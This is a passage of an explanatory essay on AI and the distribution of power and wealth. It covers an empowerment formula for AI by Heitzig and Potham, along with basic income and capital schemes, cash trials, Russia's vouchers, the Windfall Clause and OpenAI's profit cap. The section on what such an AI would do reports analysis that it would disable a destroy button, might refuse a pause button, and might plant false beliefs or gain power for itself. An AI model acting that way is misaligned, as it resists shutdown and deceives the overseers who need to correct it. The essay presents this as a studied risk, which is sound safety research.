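The AI first calculates the person's capability *C* for each goal *g*. *C* is 1 if the goal is already met and 0 if it can no longer be met. Otherwise *C* is the expected capability one step later, multiplied by a discount factor γ<sub>h</sub> between 0 and 1. Suppose someone needs two steps to reach a goal and has an 80 percent chance of success. If γ<sub>h</sub> is 0.9, their capability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.65. Heitzig and Potham say that their requirements don't fully determine this step, and that they chose the simplest form that fits.

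The AI then combines the capabilities into one person's power, *I*:

$$I_h=\log_2\sum_{g} C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

A person who can attain any one of eight goals with certainty has 3 bits of power. The parameter ζ (zeta) must be greater than 1, which rewards reliability. With ζ at 2, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of outcomes, has a capability of one half for each of four goals. The squares of these capabilities add up to 1, so this person has 0 bits.

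Only this form meets all of the following requirements. The AI must treat all goals alike, and a goal that is equally attainable in two situations must not affect which of them ranks higher, so the AI must add up some function of each capability. The ranking must stay the same if every goal takes one step longer to attain, so the function must be a power of *C*. Reliability must count in a person's favour, so the exponent must be above 1. Finally, power in unconnected parts of life must add up, so the formula must take a logarithm. Someone with four choices of job (2 bits) and eight choices of home (3 bits) then has 32 combinations (5 bits).

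### Adding up power across people

The AI combines everyone's power into a total:

$$P=-\log_2\sum_{h}2^{-\xi I_h}$$

A person whose bits correspond to an effective number of options *N* contributes 1/*N*<sup>ξ</sup> to the sum, and the total rises as the sum shrinks. When ξ (xi) is 1, someone with two options contributes a half and someone with a million contributes almost nothing. A higher ξ gives more weight to those with little power.

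Suppose an AI can either give Ana and Ben 3 bits of empowerment each (eight options each) or give Ana 9 bits (512 options) and Ben 1 bit (two options). The unequal division has the higher total, 10 bits instead of 6.

| ξ | Total with 3 bits each | Total with 9 bits and 1 bit | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.70 | −0.55 | unequal |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.41 | equal |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.99 | equal |
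| 2 | 5.00 | 2.00 | equal |

The ranking flips when ξ is about 0.44. When ξ is 1, the unequal division can never catch up, because Ben's half would keep the total at 1 even if Ana had infinitely many options.

Heitzig and Potham describe this as an aversion to inequality, but the formula is closer to the priority view than to strict equality. Ben's contribution to the total depends only on his own options, and taking options away from Ana never raises the total unless someone else gains.

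This formula can also be derived from a set of requirements. People's names must not matter, someone whose power stays the same must not affect the ranking, and adding an all-powerful person to the population must leave the total unchanged. Delaying everyone's goals equally must not change the ranking. Heitzig and Potham then need only one of two further conditions. One is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises the total, as long as the weaker one doesn't overtake the stronger. The other is that no gain to one person can make up for certain losses to an equally powerful person. Anyone who thinks that a large enough gain to one person can make up for any loss to another will reject both conditions and therefore the formula.

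The formula gives special protection to a person's last choice. If everyone has 1 bit (two options), no gains to *k* others can make up for reducing one person to zero, as long as *k* is at most 2<sup>ξ</sup> − 1. In 2025 Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1, which guarantees this protection only against gains to one other person. With three people who have two options each, taking away one person's last choice raises the total if the other two end up with more than four options each. Protecting each person's last choice against gains to the rest of humanity would require a ξ of about 33.

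The protection is stronger when other people already have many options. If everyone else has 1,024 options and ξ is 1, more than 512 of them would have to gain before the AI took away one person's last choice, however much each of them gained.

### Power over time

Finally, the AI combines the totals *P* at different times and across uncertain futures:

$$L=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\left(\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma_r^{\,t}\,2^{-\eta P_t}\right)^{\rho}$$

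It then tends to choose actions that increase *L*. Three ways of combining power over time meet the requirements, and Heitzig and Potham choose the one that discourages sacrificing power at one time for more at another.

| Parameter | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|
| γ<sub>h</sub> | goals that take longer count for more |
| ζ | reliably attainable goals count for more |
| ξ | the AI protects the least powerful people more |
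| γ<sub>r</sub> | people's power in the distant future counts for more |
| η | the AI keeps total power steadier over time |
| ρ | the AI tries harder to reduce uncertainty |
| β<sub>r</sub> | the AI follows the measure more strictly |

Heitzig and Potham advise against setting β<sub>r</sub> too high, because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and an AI that maximized it completely might ruin them. The measure could also serve as a limit. An AI could help whoever it works for, as long as it didn't reduce humanity's total power in the long run.

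### What such an AI would do

In a small first experiment in 2025, Heitzig and Potham trained a simulated robot in a grid where a locked door blocked a simulated person's way. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step aside.

The other behaviours come from mathematical analysis of toy situations or from informal reasoning. The AI would ask for confirmation before obeying a command. If a person presses the wrong button 10 percent of the time and waiting does little harm, asking once raises the person's capability from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time would lower it slightly because of the delay and the extra chances for error. The AI would also promise in advance how it will respond to commands, so that people can plan better. It would usually divide resources equally.

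The AI would also avoid overwhelming people with options. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number of options is (e<sup>β</sup> − 1)/(ζ − 1), where a higher β means that the person makes fewer mistakes. If someone is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any other given option, and ζ is 2, the AI would offer them 19 options. They would then pick the one they wanted only 53 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent if they had five options. A higher ζ would reduce the number of options, but at 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour, the AI seems to offer far too many.

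Other results are more worrying. In most cases the AI would disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help. It would usually leave a pause button working, but not if people were too likely to press it. In one simulation, a person had 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. The AI kept the pause button only if it expected the person to press it less than about one time in eleven. The more an AI helps, the lower this threshold becomes, so a superintelligence that did almost everything for us might refuse to be paused at all.

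The AI might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them cooperate, and it might gain more power for itself than for the people it helps. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure these effects are bad, since the AI would cause them only when doing so increases human power as the formula measures it, but this is reassuring only if the formula is right.

### "Empowerment is (almost) All We Need"

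Jacob Cannell, a technology entrepreneur, argued in his 2022 essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that a safe AI only has to empower us, because almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more knowledge, wealth, health and influence. We could decide later what to do with that power, so the AI wouldn't need a detailed model of human values, which are complicated and change over time.

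As evidence, he cites experiments in which a simulated assistant tried to increase another agent's choices without knowing that agent's goal. The assistant learned to open a door and, if it planned far enough ahead, to get out of the way. An assistant that planned only a few steps ahead blocked the entrance to a narrow tunnel with the reward at its end, because the other agent would have had fewer immediate choices inside.

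Many replies to the essay concern what happens when people want to use their power. Charlie Steiner objected that an AI that only wants him to be powerful would oppose his spending that power on anything. Suppose your savings double every year and you want to spend $100 on dinner. An AI that measures your power by your savings ten years from now would count the dinner as a loss of $102,400.

Cannell concedes that pure empowerment favours saving, which is why his title says "almost". He suggests using empowerment for the long term and a model of what people want for the short term. He adds that much spending converts one kind of power into another. Dinner with friends, for example, strengthens friendships, though an expensive meal eaten alone does not. Another commenter replied that someone still has to decide where the short term ends, because an AI that looks ahead too little ignores your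 future and one that looks too far ahead never lets you spend anything.

Heitzig and Potham's measure partly avoids the problem. It calculates your chance of attaining each goal given how the AI will behave, so an AI that always blocked your spending would reduce your power. But having the dinner you wanted does not itself raise the measure.

A person who wants rest is a harder case. Suppose the AI's list has 1,001 goals, of which 1,000 are different brands of washing liquid and one is being left in peace. If the person could attain all of them with certainty, losing the chance of peace would lower their measured empowerment by only 0.0014 bits, the same as losing one brand. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice of goals can distort the result, and suggest that an AI could give more weight to goals it thinks people really have. This would help the person who wants rest, but it revives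 Sen's objection to measuring happiness, because the AI would do little for people who have learned to want little.

Some people may want to give up their options. The commenter JenniferRM asked what the AI would do if, after 500 years of adventures, she decided to die. Cannell answered that it would try to prevent this, as would any fully aligned AI, because a suicidal wish usually comes from suffering that the person would rather have cured. Another reader pointed out that several countries allow euthanasia and that it can be the right choice. If an AI can never accept such a decision, it overrules the person's choice in order to protect their options.

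### Making people hungrier for power

An AI could also increase someone's power by changing what they want. One commenter compared an AI that gathers resources and gives them to you with one that brainwashes you into caring only about gathering resources. You might end up equally powerful either way, and the commenter doubted that an empowerment formula could distinguish the good case from the bad one.

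Cannell replied that a superhuman AI could make you richer more easily by doing the work itself, and that it would have to preserve your identity, because empowering a different person isn't empowering you. Steiner objected that too many of the ways values can change lead towards seeking power. He argued that even an AI that had to keep you recognisable could still try to remove every practical difference between you and anyone else who wants power.

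The strongest objection to Cannell's proposal is that people with opposite values may all want money and influence for a while, but their lives differ because of how they eventually use them.

Heitzig and Potham's formula measures a person's power by how well they could pursue each possible goal, whichever goal they have. An AI scored by this formula would therefore gain nothing by making someone greedier. But if it had some other reason to replace a person's love of music with a love of chess, doing so wouldn't lower its score. Protecting people's existing values would require a separate rule.

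### When one person's power threatens another

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to bystanders when an AI helps one person. They placed a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant on small grids with walls and boxes, using 400 randomly generated layouts. Some assistants tried to increase the user's empowerment, while others inferred the user's goal and helped with that. In 27 to 96 percent of layouts, depending on the kind of assistant, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than if the assistant had acted at random.

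The worst result came from assistants that pursued the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps, which they often did when the bystander came near the user. Assistants that had the same ability but maximized the user's empowerment did the least harm, probably because they already expected the bystander to move around.

In some layouts the bystander started trapped in a corner and the assistant left it there. This counts as a loss only because an assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved the box. Compared with having no assistant, the bystander lost nothing, so here too the result depends on the baseline.

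When Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, it helped the bystander in about half of the layouts where the original assistant had done harm, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals. In a real city, the assistant would also have to account for thousands of bystanders with little information about their abilities.

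Heitzig and Potham's total includes everyone, so their AI would hesitate to give Ana a weapon if it expected her to use it on Ben. They expect it to be even more careful about giving people the means to harm others than the means to harm themselves. But they did not study how one person's power affects another's, and their formula can miss domination almost entirely. Suppose Ben can attain any of 1,024 goals, which gives him 10 bits. Ana then gains a veto over everything he does, and the AI predicts she will use it 1 percent of the time. With ζ at 2, Ben's power falls only to 9.97 bits, although he now needs Ana's permission for everything.

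The formula has an even stranger problem with births and deaths. Adding a person lowers the total unless that person is all-powerful. If Ana and Ben have 3 bits each and ξ is 1, the total is 2. Adding a third person with 3 bits lowers it to about 1.4, although nobody is worse off. An AI could also raise the total by letting someone die, unless the dead stay on the list as people with very little power. Heitzig and Potham leave open such questions of population ethics, as well as who counts as human.

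## What a share could consist of: income, services, capital or computing power

A government that wants to give everyone 2 units a year can send cash, provide free services worth 2 units, or hand out company shares that pay 2 units in dividends. In the first year, people are about equally well off under all three. Later outcomes depend on who owns the machines that produce the 2 units. If the government sends cash, the existing owners keep the machines.

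Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the main proposals by how much control over capital each gives ordinary people. The table lists them from least control to most.

| Scheme | What each person gets | Their say over the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | whatever the owners give away | none |
| Universal basic income (UBI) | regular cash from the state | they elect the politicians who tax and regulate companies |
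| Public wealth fund | dividends from a fund the state owns | the state also votes as a shareholder on their behalf |
| Universal basic capital (UBC) | income-earning assets of their own | they vote as shareholders themselves |
| UBC with "kill switches" | the same, plus a device that can direct, stop or destroy their machines | physical control |

Suppose a company earns 100 a year and the government takes 20 in tax to pay for a universal basic income. If the company moves to a country with no such tax, the government may lose that 20. If a public fund or the citizens own a fifth of the company, they still have a right to a fifth of its dividends wherever it moves.

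Kill switches would let people stop machines from working, much as workers stop work in a strike. Trammell and Ho include them mainly to show how far the idea of control could go, and they admit that implementing them badly would carry immense risks. One angry owner could cut the power to a hospital, and a robber could force an owner to use the switch. A safer version might work only if many owners acted together.

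The ranking isn't strict. A public fund that owns a fifth of every company can replace a board of directors, while 100 people who each own a fifth of a percent may not bother to vote. A government could also hand out shares without voting rights, which would give people dividends but no say in how the companies are run.

Universal basic services (UBS) fall outside this scale. Under UBS, the state provides all essentials for free, adding food and housing to those the Nordic countries already provide. Services suit needs that differ a lot from person to person. If one person in 100 needs treatment that costs 500 a year, a health service can provide it for 5 per head, while a cash payment of 5 leaves an uninsured patient 495 short. Cash is better when people want different things. People also can't sell their right to a hospital bed, which protects them from losing it but stops them from exchanging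 it for something they need more.

### Why give capital instead of cash

People can use their UBI to buy shares or to pay for something else, such as an operation or a move. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might hand over capital anyway.

People may save too little or invest badly. They are used to living off their work and counting on the state for help, so they may not see why they need capital. A government could prevent some of the worst mistakes without giving out capital, by banning loans against future UBI payments. American law already bans loans against Social Security.

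Ownership also affects other people. If a few people own most of the machines, including drones that can build more drones, they may gain power over everyone else. Trammell and Ho compare this to the American founders' argument that widespread gun ownership also protects the owners' neighbours. Suppose that in a group of 100, each person who sells their shares gains 3 units but reduces everyone's security, including their own, by an amount worth 0.05 units per person. Each person has a reason to sell, because their own sale gains them 3 and loses them only 0.05. But if all 100 sell, each gains 3 and loses 5, so a ban on selling would leave everyone better off.

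The last reason is that large investors can do some things more cheaply. They can also buy into private companies that are closed to small savers and coordinate their shareholder votes. These advantages favour a public fund over personal accounts. But a fund that owned much of the economy would concentrate control in the government, so anyone who mainly fears concentrated power has reason to prefer personal accounts, even if they earn less.

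### Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka's model

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, ask which policies would still reduce inequality once AI can do every essential task. In their model, output *Y* requires physical capital *K* and thinking, which can come from people (*H*) or from AI software (*AI*):

$$Y=F\big(K,\;G(H,AI)\big)$$

Physical capital includes computing hardware and robots as well as ordinary machines and buildings. Capital and thinking are complements, since a robot and its instructions are each useless without the other. People and AI software are also complements while AI is only a tool, but they become substitutes once AI can do all the essential tasks by itself.

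Software is easier to copy than hardware, so as thinking becomes plentiful, hardware becomes the bottleneck. Suppose hardware and thinking each earn half of all income, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. If thinking becomes nine times as plentiful while hardware stays the same, output rises by only 80 percent, and hardware's share of income rises from 50 to 90 percent. In the long run, under full automation, physical capital earns nearly all income, leaving almost none for human work or AI software.

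This increases inequality because each person has only one brain but can own any amount of capital. In the United States, the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth.

The table shows what Growiec and colleagues expect each policy to do under full automation. In every row except the first, the government pays out the revenue as a UBI.

| Policy | Who owns the capital | Income inequality |
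|---|---|---|
| UBC | more people | falls |
| Tax on capital, including computers and robots | no change | falls |
| Sale of permits to build computers and robots | no change | falls |
| Tax on energy or land | no change | falls somewhat |
| Tax on consumption | no change | falls somewhat |
| Tax on AI software | no change | no lasting change |

A tax on AI software, such as a "token tax" on the use of AI models, is the least effective option over time because the income it taxes shrinks. At first it could reduce inequality more than a capital tax would, since fewer people own AI software than own capital. But suppose software earns 300 in an economy of 1,000, so that a 20 percent tax raises 60. If the economy grows to 10,000 and software's share falls to 1 percent, the same tax raises 20. The result is similar if some tasks still need people, except that workers keep part of the income.

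The case against a token tax is weakest where it assumes that each input earns roughly what it contributes. A company with a much better model than its competitors could keep charging a high price for it, and a tax on AI software would then keep working. The case therefore depends on good models becoming common.

Only UBC changes who owns the capital. In the earlier economy of 100 people, where owners of capital receive 950 of 1,000 units, a UBI funded by a 20 percent tax on capital income pays everyone 1.9 units a year, and so does giving everyone an equal part of a fifth of the capital. Either way, someone who owned nothing goes from 0.5 units to 2.4. But under the tax, the rich still own all their capital, and they have reasons to hide income, move it abroad, or lobby for the payment to grow more slowly than the economy. If capital income grows tenfold, people with shares automatically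 get 19 units each, while a UBI fixed at 1.9 stays there until the government raises it.

At the extreme, a 100 percent tax would produce the same equal incomes as equal ownership of all capital. Growiec and colleagues call this outcome "fully automated luxury communism", after the title of a 2019 book. They expect owners to resist the tax more than equal ownership.

UBC works in this way only if each person's share is inalienable, meaning that its holder may use it but may not sell, pledge or give it away. Otherwise, some people could collect other people's shares.

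Growiec and colleagues are less convincing about UBI. They say that an equal payment to everyone doesn't reduce inequality by itself, because it leaves the variance of incomes unchanged, and that the effect on inequality depends entirely on who pays for it. If one person has 1 and another has 9, giving each of them 10 leaves the gap at 8, but the richer person goes from having nine times as much as the poorer one to less than twice as much, which most people would call more equal.

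They also leave out how people's saving responds to each policy, so they do not answer Albrecht's objection that capital taxes discourage building. UBC might need lower taxes later, though the government first has to acquire the assets. A country can only share out capital it can reach. If foreigners own most of the robots, incomes inside the country may look fairly equal because nearly all the profits go abroad.

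### Computing power and AI agents

A share could also be a right to use computing power. Holders could use that power to run AI, rent it out, or lend it to a hospital. The share resembles a free service if they use it directly and capital if they rent it out. How much control it gives them depends on whether they own the chips or only have a claim on a data centre that somebody else can switch off.

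It matters a lot whether a right to computing power covers a fixed amount or a fixed fraction of the total. If the world's computing power doubles every year, a fixed amount falls within ten years to about a thousandth of its original share of the total, while a fixed fraction grows with the total. In Growiec and colleagues' model, income ends up going to the owners of hardware, so a fraction of the hardware would be valuable to own. A free subscription to an AI model would be worth much less in money, because software becomes cheap for everybody.

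People will mostly use computing power through AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026, first posted October 2025) argue that people can be unequal in whether they have an agent, how good it is, and how many they can run.

An AI agent may be on sale everywhere and still be useless to someone who can't afford it or whose language it handles badly. An agent's quality includes its reasoning, speed and reliability, the databases and payment systems it can reach, and its temperament, since an aggressive agent may be good at negotiating but bad at customer service. Sharp and colleagues expect reasoning and access to tools to matter most for inequality.

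Using many AI agents can make up for the weakness of each one. If one agent has a 10 percent chance of solving a problem, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one of 20 agents working independently will solve it. If the agents are near-identical copies that make the same mistakes, the chance stays close to 10 percent. Someone who can afford many different agents is therefore more like an employer than a person with a better computer.

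Agents also compete directly with one another, and equal access can mean very little when they do. An agent that finds out which benefits you qualify for and fills in the forms helps you just as much if your neighbour has a better one. In a negotiation, though, the result depends on how good the other side's agent is. Suppose a landlord and a tenant bargain over 100 units, and their agents split them in proportion to their skill. If the landlord's agent is four times as good, the tenant gets 20. If both agents become ten times better, the tenant still gets 20. A free basic agent for everyone would do a lot for people who struggle with paperwork, but much less for people facing a richer opponent. The gap might narrow if improvements beyond a certain level stop making much difference, which Sharp and colleagues think possible for many everyday uses.

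A proposal called universal basic agency treats access to AI agents as one of Rawls's primary goods. Everyone would be entitled to agents good enough to be useful, even if other people had better ones or more of them. In contests, this guarantee has the same weakness as a guaranteed minimum of political influence, because people with more can still outcompete those with only the minimum.

Stronger measures have drawbacks too. A cap on the number of agents could slow useful research, and a government that supplied everyone through one company could make the whole country dependent on it. People with few other resources would probably rely on their agents most, so a bad update or an outage would hurt them most. On Trammell and Ho's scale, an agent that somebody else runs gives its user hardly any control over capital.

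### Cash trials and Alaska's dividend

Researchers have tested giving people cash far more than giving them capital, and always in economies where recipients could look for a job and most of their neighbours had one. No trial can show how people would live if nobody's work were needed, but these trials show something about what people do with the money.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial by the research group OpenResearch. The trial involved 3,000 people in Texas and Illinois, aged 21 to 40, with an average household income of about $29,900. Two non-profits paid $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 of them, chosen at random. The other 2,000 received $50 a month for comparison.

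According to figures revised in January 2026, those who got the larger payment earned about $1,800 a year less than the comparison group, not counting the payments. The share who worked or looked for work was 4.1 percentage points lower, and they worked one or two hours less a week. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. Recipients used the extra time mostly for leisure. They did not find better jobs, and the number who completed a degree did not rise significantly.

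If machines did all the work, it would not matter that recipients worked fewer hours. The results on well-being are more worrying. Recipients felt better than the comparison group in the first year, but not in the second or third. They may have got used to the money or started to worry about the payments ending.

The same trial is the best evidence on whether people turn cash into capital. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients mostly didn't. Over three years, each received $34,200 more than someone in the comparison group. Their savings and other financial assets rose by $1,000 to $2,300, but their debts rose too, and their net worth ended up about $1,000 lower. That estimate is imprecise, though the results rule out an increase in net worth of more than $5,700. Recipients spent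 an estimated 38 to 50 cents of each dollar on things they used up quickly, such as food and rent, and another 18 to 24 cents on longer-lasting purchases, including education.

This supports the worry that people who receive cash will not end up owning much. A payment that will stop in three years gives people more reason to save than one that lasts for life, so a permanent UBI of the same size might leave them with even less capital. But half of these households had essentially no net worth to begin with, and spending the money on a better flat may have been sensible. A much larger UBI could cover people's needs and still leave them plenty to invest.

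The timing of payments also matters. *Unconditional Cash Transfers* (Crosta, Karlan and colleagues, 2024) combined 114 studies of 73 cash programmes in low- and middle-income countries and found that households spend more of regular payments and invest more of lump sums. A government that wanted people to build up capital could pay them a single lump sum, at the risk that some would lose all of it.

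Employment results look better in other American pilots. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026) counts at least 122 of them between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 randomized trials with published employment results, the share of people with a job rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo based on more than 40 pilots, concludes that cash strengthens employment. But the 122 pilots averaged only about 330 recipients, who each got roughly $12,000. OpenResearch's trial deserves more weight than a typical pilot because it paid three times as much per person to three times as many people, and its researchers checked their answers against official earnings records.

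Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly every resident, including children, a yearly dividend from the returns on a fund built with oil money. The dividend has no end date. It was as low as $331 in 1984 but has generally been above $1,000 since 1996. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the payments began. It found no effect on the share of people with a job, but the share who worked part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points.

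They explain this by two effects that cancel out. Using other studies, they calculate that extra income alone should lower the employment rate by about 1.7 percentage points, but that spending the dividend in local shops and restaurants should raise it by about 1 point. An earlier study by Feinberg and Kuehn compared Alaskans with one another and found that larger dividends reduced working hours. This fits the explanation, because a comparison within the state misses the jobs that everyone's spending creates. In a fully automated economy, the spending effect would disappear, because businesses would meet extra demand with robots instead of hiring people. The dividend is also far too small to live on, so its effects are weak evidence about people who have no other income.

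### Russia's vouchers

In the early 1990s the Russian government gave its citizens capital that they could sell. About 144 million people received a voucher with a face value of about $25, according to The Irish Times' *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians*. They had until July 1994 to exchange it for shares in their employer, bid with it for shares in other state companies, or hand it to an investment fund.

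The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out On Voucher Privatization*, written in the programme's last month, reports that an estimated 46 percent of people had invested their vouchers, 30 percent had sold them for cash, 12 percent had given them away, and 12 percent had done nothing with them. By the end of June 1994, about 40 million Russians owned shares in the privatized companies or in investment funds, according to Lieberman and Nellis (1995) in *Russia*, a World Bank volume that praised the programme's speed. Ownership had passed mainly to the companies' own managers and workers.

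Many of those who did invest got little in return. About 500 funds collected 23.2 percent of all vouchers but ended up with only about 6 percent of the companies, according to Galbithink's *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation*. Some unlicensed funds collapsed, and their directors vanished with the money. A World Bank study, *Investment Funds in Mass Privatization*, found that the surviving funds in Russia and the Czech Republic paid extremely low dividends.

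*From Soviets to oligarchs* (Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman, 2018) estimates that the richest 1 percent of Russians now receive 20 to 25 percent of all income. Rich Russians hold about as much financial wealth abroad as the entire population holds in Russia.

The right to sell does not fully explain this. Czechs also received vouchers, and Kočenda, in *Development of Ownership Structure and its Effect on Performance*, found that ownership of the Czech companies was already concentrated in 1996 and became more so by 1999. Yet inequality rose much less in the ex-communist countries of Eastern Europe than in Russia. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993) explain that the designers of the Russian programme wanted to take companies out of politicians' hands more than they wanted to promote equality, and that they had to accept what was politically possible. Selling a voucher worth $25 was also a reasonable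 choice during an economic collapse.

Russians did much better with their homes, which the state also privatized. Private housing wealth rose from less than 50 percent of national income in 1990 to about 200 percent in 2015, partly because prices rose, according to VoxEU. Recorded financial wealth did not rise from its Soviet level, according to slides from the World Inequality Database (2017). People could sell their flats too, but they knew what a flat was worth and needed somewhere to live. They parted much more easily with shares in distant factories, held through funds they had never heard of.

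A ban on selling or giving away the vouchers would have stopped the 42 percent of Russians who did so. It would not have helped the 12 percent who did nothing with theirs, or the people whose fund disappeared, so a UBC scheme would also have to enrol everyone automatically and guard against dishonest fund managers. Losing a share would matter far more after full automation than it did in Russia, where many of those who sold a voucher still had a wage or a pension. In the economy of 1,000 units, if 54 of the 100 people lost their shares as Russians did, the income of those among them who owned nothing else would fall from 2.4 units a year to 0.5, or to nothing if wages had also disappeared.

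## Schemes for collecting and owning the gains

Before anyone can receive cash, services or shares, someone has to get the money or assets from their owners. AI companies could promise part of their future profits. People around the world could buy shares in the companies, or governments could take ownership on their citizens' behalf.

### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause is a promise by an AI company to give away a large part of its profits if they ever become enormous. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) wanted companies to sign before any of them had a serious chance of earning that much. The paper measures profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, so inflation alone wouldn't trigger the promise. Like income tax rates, each of its illustrative rates applies only to the profits inside its bracket.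 The last column applies these rates to a company whose profits equal 5 percent of world output.

| Profits as a share of world output | Part of these profits given away | Amount owed, as a share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.1% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.009% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 0.8% |
| above 10% | 50% | 0 |

A company with profits equal to 5 percent of world output would owe 0.809 percent of world output, or about 16 percent of its profits. If the world produced $100 trillion a year, the company would earn $5 trillion in profit and give away $809 billion, about $100 for every person alive.

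The total owed depends heavily on how many companies share the profits. Five companies that each earned 1 percent of world output would together owe only 0.045 percent of it, an eighteenth of what one company with the same combined profit would owe. In the earlier economy of 1,000 units, where owners of capital receive 950, a single company that earned all 950 would owe 443. If 95 companies earned 10 each, they would together owe less than 9. So these brackets protect people against one company taking over the economy, but hardly at all against owners in general getting rich. They also give a company a reason to split itself up on paper.

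Companies might sign because the promise looks cheap at first. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year. Because the payments are distant and unlikely, the promise costs about $650 million in today's terms, roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

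The low cost also matters legally. American managers must act in their company's interest, but courts let them make gifts that seemed reasonable at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. The options later brought him more than $5.3 billion. That would have been absurd pay for running what was then a small company, but nobody knew in 2005 how much the options would be worth.

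Both arguments weaken as the windfall gets closer. If a company today had a one in five chance of owing $488 billion a year, starting in ten years, the promise would cost it roughly $400 billion at the same discount rate, which its managers would struggle to describe as ordinary philanthropy. The leading companies may already have missed the best time to sign.

One objection to the clause is that governments should tax the windfall instead and let voters decide how to spend it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, and suggest that the clause could release a company from its promise if the combined burden of the clause and taxes became too heavy. But a clause needs only one company's agreement rather than a political majority, and it could send money abroad, which most taxes don't. Careful drafting can close some accounting loopholes, but O'Keefe and colleagues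 admit that the clause probably can't stop a company that deliberately breaks its word.

### What happened to OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI once made a similar promise. In 2019 it was a non-profit that needed far more money than donors would give, so it created a for-profit arm and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond the caps would go to the non-profit, for the benefit of humanity.

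The cap lasted six years, until OpenAI turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The directors of such a company may weigh a public mission against profit. Investors received ordinary shares with uncapped returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's board. It received about 26 percent of the company and a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions and allowed the change.

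Whether the non-profit gained or lost depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps would have let investors and employees collect $1 trillion in total. The table leaves out the right to extra shares and any later share sales that shrink the foundation's stake.

| Total paid to all owners | Non-profit's part with the caps | Non-profit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1.2 trillion | $0.2 trillion | $0.31 trillion |
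| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The foundation does better under the new arrangement if OpenAI is only moderately successful, and much worse if the company earns the kind of windfall the cap was meant for. OpenAI made the change because it needed money from investors, who wanted ordinary shares. The public still keeps something, since 26 percent of one of the world's most valuable companies is a great deal of money for a charity. But OpenAI dropped its promise before the windfall arrived, when keeping the promise would still have cost fairly little money.

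The people who were supposed to benefit had no part in the negotiation. The non-profit's board acted for humanity while also overseeing a company that wanted to raise money, and only the attorneys general could hold it to the old terms. A Windfall Clause would have the same problem unless some independent body could sue to enforce it and had no reason to settle for less. A company could give that body shares now, so that the body would not have to rely on a promise of future profits.

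### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more ordinary companies develop AGI and sell shares to people, pension funds and governments all over the world. He would rather people buy a share of the gains this way than wait to be given one. He thinks the present situation already roughly resembles this model, so the proposal is partly an argument against nationalizing the companies.

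In his main example, an American company called AGI Corp sells several classes of shares. All carry the same right to profits, but a class A share has 1 vote, a class B share 10 and a class C share 1,000. Anyone in the world could buy class A. Class B and C might be open only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and founders could receive some of class C. Any single country's holdings might be limited to 20 percent.

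Bostrom says these numbers are only illustrations and that votes should ideally be widely spread too, but they show that one group can receive most of the profits while another holds most of the votes. If AGI Corp had 900 class A shares, 90 class B and 10 class C, the class C holders would receive 1 percent of the profits and cast 85 percent of the votes, while the class A holders would receive 90 percent of the profits and cast under 8 percent of the votes.

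The American government could still regulate AGI Corp and block products it thought unsafe. It would promise not to nationalize the company, force foreigners to sell their shares, or impose special punitive taxes. To make the promise harder to break, the company could put data centers in several countries. Foreign governments could hold cryptographic keys, so the data centers would stop working if, say, two-thirds of those governments objected to how the United States was treating investors.

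Bostrom compares a private company open to foreign investors with an American state project like the Manhattan Project. The state project would give no ownership to the 95.8 percent of people who live outside the United States. It might not be very democratic for Americans either. In Congress, only a handful of leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after Franklin Roosevelt died. With a private company, the government and the shareholders can restrain each other. Rival countries could also buy shares, which would give them a little less reason to race against the project or sabotage it.

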